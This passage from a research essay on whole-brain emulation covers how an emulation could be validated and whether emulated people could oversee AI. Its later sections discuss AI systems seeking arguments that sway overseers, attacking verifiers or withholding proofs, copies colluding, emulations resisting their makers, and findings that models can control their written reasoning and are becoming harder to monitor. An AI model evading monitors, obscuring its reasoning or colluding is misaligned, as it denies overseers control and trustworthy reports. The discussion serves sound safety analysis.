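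A broader reply is that brains tolerate much damage and variation. Worms whose connections differ in many places still show normal worm behaviour. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20% of their model's neurons, the simulated fly still reached an average of 2.5 out of 3 odour sources. But when they removed only the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, the fly reached none and its legs almost stopped.

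A wrong learning rule affects every synapse of its type each time that synapse changes, so its errors would tend to push in the same direction and build up, whereas the random errors from scattered damage might partly cancel. Living brains are also resilient partly because they are plastic. People recover abilities after a stroke partly by relearning them, and neurons adjust their own excitability to keep activity within a workable range. An emulation would share this resilience only if its rules for change were good enough to provide it.

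The evidence of tolerance is also mostly about basic abilities, such as speaking, thinking or finding an odour. Damage to the frontal lobes can leave a person's speech and intelligence largely intact while changing their judgment and character, the qualities an overseer would be chosen for. A wrong rule would also keep acting for as long as the emulation ran, whereas a patient can usually stop taking a drug. Operators could limit the drift by restarting the copy from its scan every few days, but it would then lose whatever it had learned about the systems it was overseeing.

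## What would count as validating an emulation

An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could pass every test on its first day and fail a few months later. Anyone who plans to rely on one therefore has to decide beforehand which tests it must pass and for how long it must keep passing them. Researchers have not agreed on a list of tests, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this one of three challenges that will shape the next phase of research. The right tests also depend on what the emulation is for.

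### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, ranks possible achievements in levels, from an inventory of a brain's parts to the continuation of a particular person. The workshop behind it left social consequences aside, so the table's last column adds what each level could contribute to AI safety.

| Level | What it requires | Possible safety use |
|---|---|---|
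| 1a. Parts list; 1b. Complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components; a detailed three-dimensional image | None directly |
| 2. Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, ready for a model | None directly |
| 3. Functional emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Research into which details matter |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning | AI with a human-like design, but no particular person's values |
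| 5. Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one brain, with most of its memories and skills | A copy of someone chosen for good judgment |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job | An overseer who can do the work |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience like the original's | Not needed for oversight, but relevant to how people should treat the copy |
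| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being the same person, or a continuation of them | As for 6b |

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 1 to 5 because they consider the three versions of level 6 poorly understood and hard to test. Level 4 might satisfy people who hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align. The plan to copy a trustworthy person requires level 5, because a record of good judgment belongs to one individual, and level 6a, because the copy has to do an overseer's job.

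No worm or fly model has reached level 4. Even level 5 requires only that the emulation's activity resemble the original brain's more closely than any other brain's does, and that the emulation keep "most" of the original's memories and skills. An emulation could keep 95% of them and still lack the caution for which people chose the original.

### Predicting neural activity

The weakest test of a model is to hide part of a recording of an animal's neurons and see whether the model can predict the hidden part. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set up this test for almost an entire vertebrate brain. They held a six-day-old zebrafish larva by the head, left its tail free, and projected moving images that responded to its attempts to swim. A microscope imaged the brain every 0.9 seconds for about two hours, recording the activity of 71,721 neurons during nine kinds of visual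 display.

A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity and has to predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score for each step ahead is the mean absolute error

MAE = (1/N) Σ |â_n − a_n|

averaged over all the test forecasts, where N is the number of neurons, a_n is the recorded activity of neuron n and â_n is the prediction.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and most models beat it. The other, which predicts each neuron's usual response at that point in the display, was harder to beat. With 4 frames of context, only 53 of 120 test runs beat it on the last of the 32 frames.

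Given 256 frames, a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as models that combined information from many neurons. A model can therefore score near the top without representing any influence of one neuron on another, and an emulation has to reproduce those influences.

Newer forecasters do use information from other neurons. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes two AI-written programs, one for general forecasts and one for the next frame, which between them beat all the original methods when given 4 frames. A third program, the most biological, simulated the electrical behaviour of each neuron's membrane, with a learned correction for the neurons' effects on one another. It was not the most accurate, and only matched the ordinary forecasting methods.

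Nobody knows the lowest error a perfect model could achieve on ZAPBench, because some of the brain's activity is random and some depends on smells, sounds and chemical signals that the experiment did not record. A worse model can also have a lower average error. Suppose a neuron is active (1) in a random tenth of frames and inactive (0) in the rest. A model in which the neuron never fires has an average error of 0.10. A model in which it fires at random in a tenth of frames, as the real neuron does, has an average error of 0.18, because the predicted active frames rarely coincide with the real ones. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is limited and suggest also checking whether the predicted activity fluctuates realistically.

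Researchers cannot compare a model that forecasts a real fish's neural activity well with the fish's true circuit. The 2008 roadmap suggested testing methods on artificial data for which researchers already know the answer. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) did this with a simulated zebrafish whose 36-unit circuit turns moving patterns into swimming. An AI system wrote and improved candidate models of the circuit. On familiar patterns, the best candidate's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods.

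But the candidate did much worse on a pattern that was absent from its training, and its connections were wrong. One group of neurons in the simulated fish receives its signals from an earlier stage of the visual system, but in the candidate these neurons mostly drove one another. The researchers then repeated the search using information about which connections existed, but not how strong they were. The best model from this search did far better on the new pattern and recovered the correct signs and relative strengths of the connections. Its connection error was more than 30 times smaller. This is good evidence that a connectome helps, although a real brain is much noisier than this circuit and researchers cannot observe all of it.

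A correct model can also fail a prediction test if it lacks sensory input. When Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski removed that input from the true circuit of a simulated fish, the circuit predicted activity less accurately than repeating each neuron's recent average did. The circuit falls silent without input, but the simulated fish was watching moving patterns throughout.

### Stimulating and removing neurons

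Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, and its signal reaches A slightly earlier. A's activity will then predict B's well, so a model in which A excites B will pass any test based on passive recordings. But if an experimenter activates A with a flash of light, B will respond in the model and stay silent in the animal. Stimulating neurons directly thus exposes models that reproduce correlations in activity but get their causes wrong. The worm signal atlas supplies the data for such tests on C. elegans.

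*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) recommends scoring a model on its forecasts, on how well it recovers the rules that generate the activity, and on its predictions for disturbances absent from its training data. It argues that forecasts alone are not enough to judge a model intended for experiments or control. The simulated zebrafish supports this. When the researchers pushed all its units to high activity and let them settle, the model with the wrong connections oscillated, while the model that had received the wiring followed the true circuit closely.

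Removing neurons is a similar test. If killing a cell stops a worm from reversing, deleting that cell from the model should stop the simulated worm from reversing too. But there are about 4.5 million ways to choose three of the worm's 302 neurons, so experimenters can try only a small sample. Most stimulation experiments also last seconds or minutes, which is too short to reveal errors that develop slowly.

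### Comparing the model with other wiring

The digital sphinx showed why lifelike behaviour needs checking against a rewired control that gets the same training and has its settings chosen separately. If the model with the real wiring does clearly better, the trained parts and the body cannot fully explain its performance. But the model may still have the signs of some connections wrong, as Jin and colleagues' trained fly model did.

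Outperforming a scrambled network is also too weak a test for a model that is supposed to copy an individual. A better control is the connectome of another animal of the same species. If a model of one zebrafish predicts that fish's activity equally well with another zebrafish's wiring, it has captured only what zebrafish have in common.

This control requires activity and wiring data from the same animal. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, reports matching the two for most neurons in one larval zebrafish. Individual larvae should differ in ways a model could capture, because correlations in activity between brain regions are distinctive enough to identify a larva from one day to the next.

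### New situations and long runs

ZAPBench reserves one of its nine displays entirely for testing. One forecasting method did badly on it because it relied on descriptions of the displays and had not been trained on this one. The video-based method, which was the best overall with 4 frames of context, outperformed the others on the reserved display only when predicting the next frame.

These tests are still mild, since the new display is another moving image in the same apparatus. Haspel and colleagues set a broader standard for the worm: at a minimum, a single model should crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and, in males, mate. They also expect it to produce more complex behaviour, such as fleeing predators and avoiding pathogens. If modellers fitted the model only to the basic actions and it also produced the complex behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence than another accurate simulation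 of crawling.

Even so, success in many new situations puts only a rough limit on the failure rate. If a model handles 300 situations without failing, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such situations. But this holds only if the 300 are a random sample of the situations it will face, and nobody can draw such a sample for a model that will oversee AI systems that do not exist yet.

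An emulation should also be tested over long periods, because slow errors are hard to catch early. The Asterisk essay on worm simulation argues that a good simulated worm should keep behaving like a real one without accumulating error. Suppose a wrong learning rule makes an emulation 0.1% less cautious each day. After a week it has lost 0.7% of its caution, which no practical test would detect, but after a year it has lost about 31%. Daily errors of the same size but random direction would typically add up to only about 2% in a year.

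Worms live so briefly that researchers could compare a model's behaviour with a real worm's over its whole life. Neural recordings cover much less time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the longest in any species they surveyed covers at most about a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Testing a human emulation for as long as it would be used might take years, and its operators would want to rely on it in the meantime.

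### Reading one worm's memory

A copy of an individual should also know what that individual learned. Kaufman's proposal, mentioned earlier, was to train worms differently and see whether their copies differed in the same way. With a trained and an untrained worm, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Researchers take two genetically identical worms of the same age and choose one at random for training. This worm meets a smell it likes together with something harmful. The untrained worm meets the same smell and the same harm, but at separate times, so that exposure and stress alone cannot explain any difference.
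2. They briefly test both worms with this smell and with a second attractive smell that played no part in the training. The trained worm should avoid only the first smell.
3. They preserve both worms immediately and map their wiring and molecules. Wiring alone might miss the memory, because learning need not add or remove any synapses.
4. Modellers who do not know which worm is which build a model from each scan. They use the same rules for both and see no data on either worm's behaviour.
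5. They place the models in identical simulated dishes. The trained worm's copy should avoid the first smell and approach the second, while the untrained worm's copy should approach both.
6. They repeat the experiment with more pairs. A coin toss would identify the trained worm in one pair half the time, but in all of ten pairs only once in 1,024 attempts.

The modellers must not tune their rules on scans labelled "trained" and "untrained". If they did, the software might learn to recognise a chemical trace of training and switch on avoidance without reproducing the memory. Testing the copy with the second smell also helps, because a copy that had merely become sluggish or fearful would avoid both smells.

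No worm model appears to have passed such a test. Success would show that the method can recover a simple memory from a dead animal, which would be the best evidence so far that emulation can copy individuals. It would not show that the copy could keep learning correctly. To check that, researchers could teach the copy the opposite lesson and compare its progress with that of living worms.

### How much error to allow

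None of these tests should require exact agreement. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect the whole system, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic. Suppose an error of one part in a million doubles every 50 milliseconds. After 20 doublings, or one second, it is as large as the signal. Making the model a thousand times more precise would delay this by only half a second.

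Even the original brain would not repeat itself exactly. Its synapses release neurotransmitter partly at random, and stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error is smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original did.

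To apply this standard, researchers need to know how much animals differ from one another and how much one animal varies between repeats. Suppose they record worm A's neurons while exposing it to a series of smells, then compare this recording with three others. The figures in this example are invented.

| Compared with a recording of worm A | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model of worm A | 0.60 |
| Recording of another worm | 0.65 |
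| Second recording of worm A | 0.90 |

The model's correlation of 0.60 with worm A should be compared with 0.90, worm A's correlation with itself, rather than with a perfect 1. The model is almost as similar to worm A as another worm is, which is respectable for a model of worms in general. But it fails as a copy of worm A, even by the standard of level 5, because another worm's brain resembles worm A's more closely than the model does.

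A convincing copy of worm A would have to match it more closely than the average of many worms does, so a correlation just above 0.65 would not be enough. Averaging recordings largely cancels out individual peculiarities, so the average resembles worm A more than a single other worm typically does. If each worm's activity is a shared pattern plus independent differences of similar size, the correlation between worm A and the average approaches √0.65, or about 0.81, as more worms are included. A model could therefore reach 0.81 without containing anything specific to worm A.

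The upper limit is slightly higher than 0.90. Both recordings of worm A contain noise, but a perfect model with its noise switched off would be compared with only one noisy recording, so it would score √0.90, or about 0.95. A score between 0.81 and 0.95 is therefore evidence that a model has captured the individual. A model can also have a high average score while failing completely on a few important neurons, so researchers should report the results for each neuron and behaviour separately.

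To validate a model of a species, researchers could use the population of differing worms that Haspel and colleagues plan to simulate. The responses of a thousand simulated worms to any stimulus should vary as much as those of a thousand real worms, so a model that always behaves like the average worm would fail.

An error within an individual's normal range can still be dangerous if it always goes in the same direction. A person might be slightly more impatient on some days than on others. A copy that was slightly more impatient every day would look normal in any single interview but might make noticeably different decisions over a year.

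### Testing a copy of a person

Researchers can record a large share of a worm's neurons and stimulate many of them before scanning kills it, and they can repeat the procedure with hundreds of worms. Scanning also kills a person, so a particular person can be scanned only once, and nobody can go back afterwards to make a measurement that was missed.

Single-neuron recordings made beforehand would cover very little of a person's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such recordings are made in people only in clinical settings and sample tiny volumes. Recording 3,000 neurons would capture one in every 29 million. Scalp electrodes and brain scanners cover much more of the brain but cannot distinguish individual neurons. They could show whether a copy had normal sleep stages or seizures, which is roughly level 3, but not whether it had the right memories.

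Most of the evidence would therefore come from behaviour. At the limit of level 6a, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original cannot tell its answers from that person's. Friends might notice a wrong sense of humour or a forgotten holiday, but a language model trained on the person's messages might also fool them, at least for a while. Friends also know someone mainly from ordinary life, and few have seen them make the decisions an AI overseer would face.

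An emulated person may also realise that a conversation is a test, particularly if they remember agreeing to the scan. If failing could lead to deletion or alteration, they have a reason to answer as the original would have, even where their own inclinations have changed. An honest copy whose judgment had shifted slightly might still report feeling the same as before.

Testers could study the copy in ways that they can't study a living person. They could restart it from the same saved state, present one case a thousand times with small changes, and inspect every simulated neuron. The copy would not remember earlier runs, so some tests could look like ordinary work. Testers could find inconsistencies, or a difference between what the copy says and what it does when it believes nobody is watching, but they could not learn from these tests how the original would have behaved.

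The 2008 roadmap suggests another check, which does not need the original. Researchers could run a very detailed emulation alongside a simpler one and see when they begin to differ. If they do, the simpler one has left out something that matters. If they agree, the missing detail may be unimportant, but both could still contain the same error from the scan they share.

### What recordings before the scan could catch

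The original will not be available after the scan, so records for testing the copy against it have to be made beforehand. An independent group should keep some of them sealed, because engineers cannot test the copy with a record they have already used to tune it.

| Defect in the copy | Why conversation might miss it | Record that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost private memories | Friends do not know them, and the copy may fill gaps plausibly | Sealed accounts of private events, and random facts learned for the test |
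| A small shift in caution or honesty | It looks like ordinary variation between days | Many decisions on fixed cases, with repeats on different days |
| Slightly wrong learning rules | The effects take weeks or months to appear | Months of data on how the person learned, forgot and changed their mind |
| Wrong reactions to fatigue or pressure | Interviews are usually calm and short | Decisions made when tired, rushed or under social pressure |
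| The right behaviour from the wrong internal causes | The answers are the same | Recordings of neurons, for the small areas they cover |
| Failure in a situation nobody foresaw | No tester thinks to include it | None |
| No conscious experience | The copy may describe experience just as the original did | None |

The sealed facts would be the human equivalent of the trained worm. The person could memorise 40 random word pairs shortly before the scan, with the list kept from the engineers. If the copy recalls about as many pairs as the original did in earlier practice tests, it must have got them from the scanned brain, since no diary or message contains them. This would be strong evidence of copied memory but much weaker evidence of copied character, because someone can remember a list perfectly after their judgment has changed.

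A shift in judgment is harder to detect because the important decisions may be rare. Suppose the original would wrongly approve 2% of dangerous requests and the copy would approve 4%. Both would refuse nearly all of them, so a short test would probably not reveal the difference. Testers would need roughly 1,100 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The copy could supply these easily, but the original would have to judge that many realistic cases before the scan. The result might not apply to dangerous requests that later came in a form nobody had anticipated.

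Records made during a person's life can also go out of date. Illness, grief or a change of opinion might alter the person between the last recording and the scan, and testers could then mistake that change for an error in the copy. Regular recordings up to the scan would reduce this problem, and repeating them over several years would show how much the person normally changes.

Some defects in an emulation could not be detected from any record, so confidence that they were absent would have to come from the method's success with other brains. If the same scanning and modelling procedure had reproduced individual memories, learning and reactions to stress in hundreds of mice or monkeys, it would be more reasonable to trust it with a person. But tests on those animals could not show whether the procedure preserves a person's honesty about technical work or willingness to refuse an order.

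## Could emulated people be trusted to oversee AI?

Even a perfect copy of someone honest and careful might be a poor overseer, because it would live in conditions that no human has experienced, on a computer that somebody else controls. Undetected defects would add to the risk, but most objections to emulated overseers apply even without them. How serious these objections are depends partly on the job the copy is given.

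### Four proposed jobs

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, once planned to emulate the worm and later proposed a way to emulate people. The plan aims to run emulated safety researchers fast enough to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds dangerous AI. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue, he discusses it with Anders Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and the dialogue's organiser.

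Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One thought today's researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that they would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and that everyone would die when someone used it. A third pointed out that AI developers might ignore even a good result, since they could already avoid the danger by not building such systems. Dalrymple wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn. Even if they could learn, he did not think the plan "saves the world", which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

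Being unable to learn would matter a great deal in research. One reader imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and suspected a copy with frozen weights would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the preceding months. A frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of physics but could not spend a year building one new idea on another. Dalrymple thought frozen copies might still be enough if researchers could split hard problems into small pieces for separate copies to solve, but he was unsure whether that works.

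The second job is to oversee AI systems. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described emulation as an unstable stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Salamon thought they could probably also design it more safely. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a developer with a four-year lead over its rivals would have 4,000 years of thinking time. The developer could also test each emulated person repeatedly from the same starting state and give them a carefully limited role.

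Emulated overseers would speed up along with the computers. If new chips run an AI program ten times as fast, a living supervisor has a tenth as long to consider each of the program's actions, while an emulated supervisor who also runs ten times as fast can think about each one as much as before.

In the third proposal, an emulated person is the starting point for a more capable mind. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a fast emulation would be more capable than its original and still share the original's goals, which would prove that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. The essay's weak claim is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. Its strong claim is that the two could agree almost perfectly, which the author believes of some people but not all.

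The essay's practical plan is to train an AI from scratch, without a brain scan, to predict a person's actions, using recordings of the person's brain activity as a guide. Engineers would gradually supply older and older recordings, so that the AI had to model the person's thinking rather than detect a decision already made. One objection is that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. Suppose someone approves 70% of a certain kind of request. A copy only has to approve or refuse, but a predictor has to work out the 70%, perhaps by simulating hundreds of decisions. Training might therefore produce something more capable than the person, with aims of its own. The author accepts the objection but hopes that good brain recordings will make prediction easy enough to avoid the problem. The result would still be a fitted model, and the digital sphinx showed that such a model can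 produce lifelike behaviour from the wrong mechanism.

The fourth job is to be a working example of human values for researchers to study. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives a reason to want one, since its author suspects that any AI reliably aligned with a person would have to contain something like an emulation of them. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition replies that AI models trained on human writing already contain a rich picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people without a fatal brain scan. One emulation would also represent only one person. This job is the least risky of the four because the emulation would have no power over anything, but it is also the one with the closest substitutes for emulation.

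### The argument for emulated overseers

The plan to have copies of trusted people oversee AI relies on four premises:

1. A copy keeps the values of the person it came from.
2. Those values survive copying, high speed, isolation and power.
3. Copies can catch one another's mistakes.
4. Overseers of this kind can judge systems more capable than themselves.

Someone who is 80% confident in each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be 41% confident that all four are true. But the premises are not fully independent. If copies are good at catching one another's mistakes, each copy's values do not need to be quite so stable.

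### Why human values are not enough

*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, concludes that even the best uploaded people "are not aligned". It uses the example of a perfect copy of Joseph Stalin, which would have human values, to show that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. Societies need locks and police because people are not aligned with one another. The essay describes a truly aligned agent as one with no self-interest at all, a standard that even devoted parents do not meet.

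This is a good reason not to give any emulated person unlimited power, but an overseer does not have to be morally perfect. A safety inspector who wants a pay rise can still report a cracked pipe. Supporters of emulation can also choose whom to copy, preferably people who have told unwelcome truths to their own disadvantage. Such a record is evidence that a person can be trusted, although it comes from a life with ordinary powers and consequences, which an emulation might not have.

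The choice of volunteers may be narrow, because scanning kills them. A reader of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected volunteers to be "deeply atypical" and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others mentioned astronauts, terminally ill people, and the 31 climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top. The first reader answered that astronauts expect to come home, and that volunteers would also have to be good at the work. Terminally ill volunteers seem the best answer to this objection, since they would give up much less. But illness can affect judgment, so their records from healthier years might not describe the person in the scan.

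A copy can also have exactly the original's values and still want things that conflict with the interests of the people who made it, because some values are about the person who holds them. If someone wants to stay alive and keep their home, their emulation will want itself to stay alive, and may find that it has no legal claim to the home. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* acknowledges that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to take back what it regards as its own life.

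### Copying, speed, isolation and power

An emulation running 10,000 times faster than its colleagues would wait about nine years while they slept for one night. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that such an emulation might go insane, but expects competent planners to avoid it. They could choose a lower speed, or run several emulated people at the same speed so that they had company. The group would still be isolated from everyone else. At 100 times normal speed, they would wait almost two years for an answer that took the outside world a week.

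Over such long periods, people change. According to the essay, a copy will probably drift from its original unless it keeps studying the original, which is impossible if scanning killed that person. Defenders of emulation reply that people usually approve of how their values have changed. But people judge such changes by their new values, so their approval is weak evidence that their earlier selves would have agreed.

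Salamon pointed out that operators could save a copy in a good state and restore that state whenever the copy changed. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers copies that consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values can diverge. Either method would limit drift but also lose learning, so some person or system would have to decide which memories to pass on to the next copy, and would gain a good deal of influence over it.

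The objection that emulated people would misuse power is harder to answer. *3. Uploading* notes that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, and expects uploads who can upgrade themselves to race one another for control. It proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. Making this a condition for emulated oversight would be circular, since supporters want emulated overseers because nobody knows how to build an AI that trustworthy.

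Ordinary legal limits might be enough for an overseer with a narrow role, such as one that can pause an AI system and report to a board of living people but cannot spend money, copy itself or give orders. It could still cause delays or stay silent about a danger, but it would have few ways to seize control. The essay also suggests that all copies of one person should share a single vote, so that nobody can win an election by copying themselves. A narrow role gives up some of the benefit of speed, though. If the board takes a week to answer, a fast overseer can stop an AI system quickly but must wait a week for a decision on what happens next.

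### Copies with the same faults

Checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each overseer misses a certain kind of dangerous action with probability p. In a fraction c of cases all the overseers think alike, so they either all notice the danger or all miss it. In the other cases their mistakes are independent. The probability that all n of them miss the danger is

P = c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ

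The table uses a p of 10%. The values of c are invented, since nobody has any emulated people to measure.

| How often the overseers think alike (c) | All of 3 miss the danger | All of 100 miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 10% |
| Half the time | 5.05% | 5% |
| A fifth of the time | 2.08% | 2% |
| Never | 0.1% | Practically never |

P cannot fall below c·p, however many overseers there are. A hundred copies of one person who start from the same scan and see the same evidence would be near the top row, so they would be barely more effective than three copies. The formula also understates the risk because it assumes that dangers arise at random. An AI system trying to escape supervision might search for arguments that work on its overseers, and an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

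Identical copies can still catch slips caused by tiredness or bad luck. Operators could also give the same case to a fresh copy and to one that has worked for a year. If the two disagreed, the older copy might have drifted or simply learned something. But this comparison cannot reveal a fault that the original person had.

Copies might also be unwilling to report one another. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override human values or help solve global coordination problems. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful species and organisations often enforce shared values and loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. If Hanson is right, a million copies are less likely to conspire than Shulman feared, but a team of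 five copies checking one another's work would still be a weak safeguard, because loyalty is strongest in small groups.

The obvious remedy is to choose people from different professions and countries who do not share loyalties. This would reduce c, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero, because the members would still share human biases, and defects in the scanning method might affect them all in the same way. The selection process could also introduce a shared fault. For example, a committee that chose everyone for skill in philosophy would probably end up with a group whose views on religion were far from typical.

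### Whoever controls the computer

An emulated inspector who refuses to sign a document can't leave, call a lawyer or talk to a journalist, as a human could, unless the people running the computer allow it. Those people could also edit its memories, show it false evidence or threaten it with years of pain. *3. Uploading* warns that torture and mind control would be far more effective in a virtual world than in the physical one. Even *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which is much more hopeful, accepts that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, although it expects this to be rare.

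Restarting a copy is a subtler form of pressure. Suppose an overseer would wrongly approve a dangerous request 2% of the time, depending on its mood and the wording of the request. An operator who restarts it and rewords the request after every refusal has a 51% chance of getting an approval within 35 attempts and an 87% chance within 100. The copy that approves would be sincere and would not remember the refusals.

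An emulated overseer is therefore only as independent as the owner of its hardware allows. If an AI company controlled the computers its overseers ran on, their approval would mean little to anyone outside the company. The overseers would need computers run by an independent body, a permanent record of every restart and edit, and private contact with people outside. Spreading a mixed group of overseers across several countries would make it harder for one government to coerce them all. The computers would also have to be secure against the AI systems being supervised, since an AI that broke in would gain the owner's powers.

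One reader of *3. Uploading* saw full access to an emulated brain as an advantage. The reader argued that neuroscientists already know a lot about brains, so they might be able to edit, monitor and control an upload until it was far more aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader called this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if human survival depended on it. Treating an upload this way would be cruel, and it would also weaken the reason for using a person at all. After enough editing, the overseer would have the editors' values, so their record of good judgment would matter more than the volunteer's.

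### Judging a more capable system

Some work is easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. An overseer with plenty of time could check the steps of a long proof, or test a program whose author was much more intelligent.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers a superintelligent AI that is confined to a computer and may only answer mathematical questions with proofs that a program verifies. The AI might still withhold certain proofs to mislead its users, or attack the verifying program. There is no such program for most questions about safety. An emulated overseer deciding whether a new training method will produce an honest AI can examine the evidence more slowly and carefully than a living person could, but the extra time doesn't help if the decision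 depends on an idea the overseer is unable to think of.

People supervise experts who know more than they do. Judges and hospital boards ask for explanations, hear from rival experts and refuse permission when the answers are poor. Emulated overseers could do the same with AI systems, and this approach seems reasonable while the systems are only somewhat more capable than people. But it requires that the rival experts don't collude and that the overseers can understand the explanations, and neither is a safe assumption when the systems are far more capable. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a limited period but has little support beyond it.

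Supporters could try to extend that period by making the overseers more intelligent, but Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". The memo similarly points out that small chemical changes already alter personality, and that a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger change. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulated person could safely write software tools that work for reasons the person understands. That seems right, because such tools don't change the person's mind, but living people can use them too.

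A more ambitious plan would upgrade the overseer in small steps and have earlier versions approve each step. But every approval would require a less capable mind to judge a more capable one, and it is uncertain whether it could. Small risks would also add up. If each upgrade had a 1% chance of causing an undetected change in values, 50 upgrades would have about a 39% chance of causing at least one. Competition would also pressure developers to skip the checks. Salamon noted that values could be lost if developers learned to engineer job skills separately from the human traits that usually come with them.

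### Emulated people compared with AI models

AI developers already use AI models to monitor other AI models, so emulated overseers would have to improve on that. According to the memo, this is doubtful because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and because developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI models than anyone has put into a human being. The memo also argues that even a perfect copy of a person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary life.

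Recent evidence makes the AI models look less transparent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute bases this on its own tests of new models before their release, and it mentions a recent incident during testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties have weakened faster than they expected.

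One thing monitors read is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, used two indirect measures of how easily this reasoning can be monitored: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call the measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way.

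The memo was about the internal states of models, so these findings do not refute it. A developer can still record every number inside a model, however little its written reasoning reveals. But that record is useful only to someone who can interpret it, and the same is true of a recording of every simulated neuron in an emulation. An emulated person would not have to write down any reasoning, and could lie in an interview as living people do. So the reports reduce the advantage of AI models over emulated people, but they do not give emulated people an advantage.

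The best argument for emulated people is that humans have long experience of judging one another. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg argued that human minds usually go wrong in ways that are "human, all too human". People know to look for ambition, resentment and exhaustion, and they have designed audits and courts with these in mind. An AI model may fail in a way that nobody has seen before. Sandberg recognised that the argument requires a mind that really is human, and not a "humanish" one that looks similar but works differently. Much good human behaviour also depends on things like having friends, a reputation and something to lose, and an emulated overseer might lose many of these restraints while keeping its human motives.

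Any comparison should also include the living people who could do the job now.

| | Living person | Emulated person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of values | Upbringing and experience | The person in the scan | Training |
| Types of failure | Familiar | Familiar if the copy is accurate and lives a tolerable life | Often unfamiliar |
| What monitors can examine | Behaviour, and very little of the brain | Behaviour and every simulated neuron, with no proven way to read thoughts | Behaviour, internal numbers that are hard to interpret, and written reasoning that is becoming less reliable |
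| Who can edit or restart the overseer | Nobody | Whoever controls the computer | Whoever controls the computer |
| Shared faults | Some, because all are human | Nearly all, between copies of one person | Many, between copies of one model |

People and AI models probably have somewhat different faults, so a group containing both should miss fewer dangers than a group of only one kind. But living people can already provide that variety, and unlike emulated people, they can't be restarted until they agree. Emulated people would help only if oversight needed faster or more human judgment than living people could supply, and only if the computing cost was bearable.

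### The ethics of confining and using emulated people

Many of the safeguards that would make an emulated overseer safer would be serious wrongs if applied to a living person. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* through the imaginary case of Emma, whom a company builds from averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company then tests and corrects her for billions of subjective years and sells copies of her as workers.

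Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities and denial of political rights. To justify making her, the company would have to answer all ten charges and show that it had not overlooked other wrongs, including harms that biological humans cannot experience or imagine.

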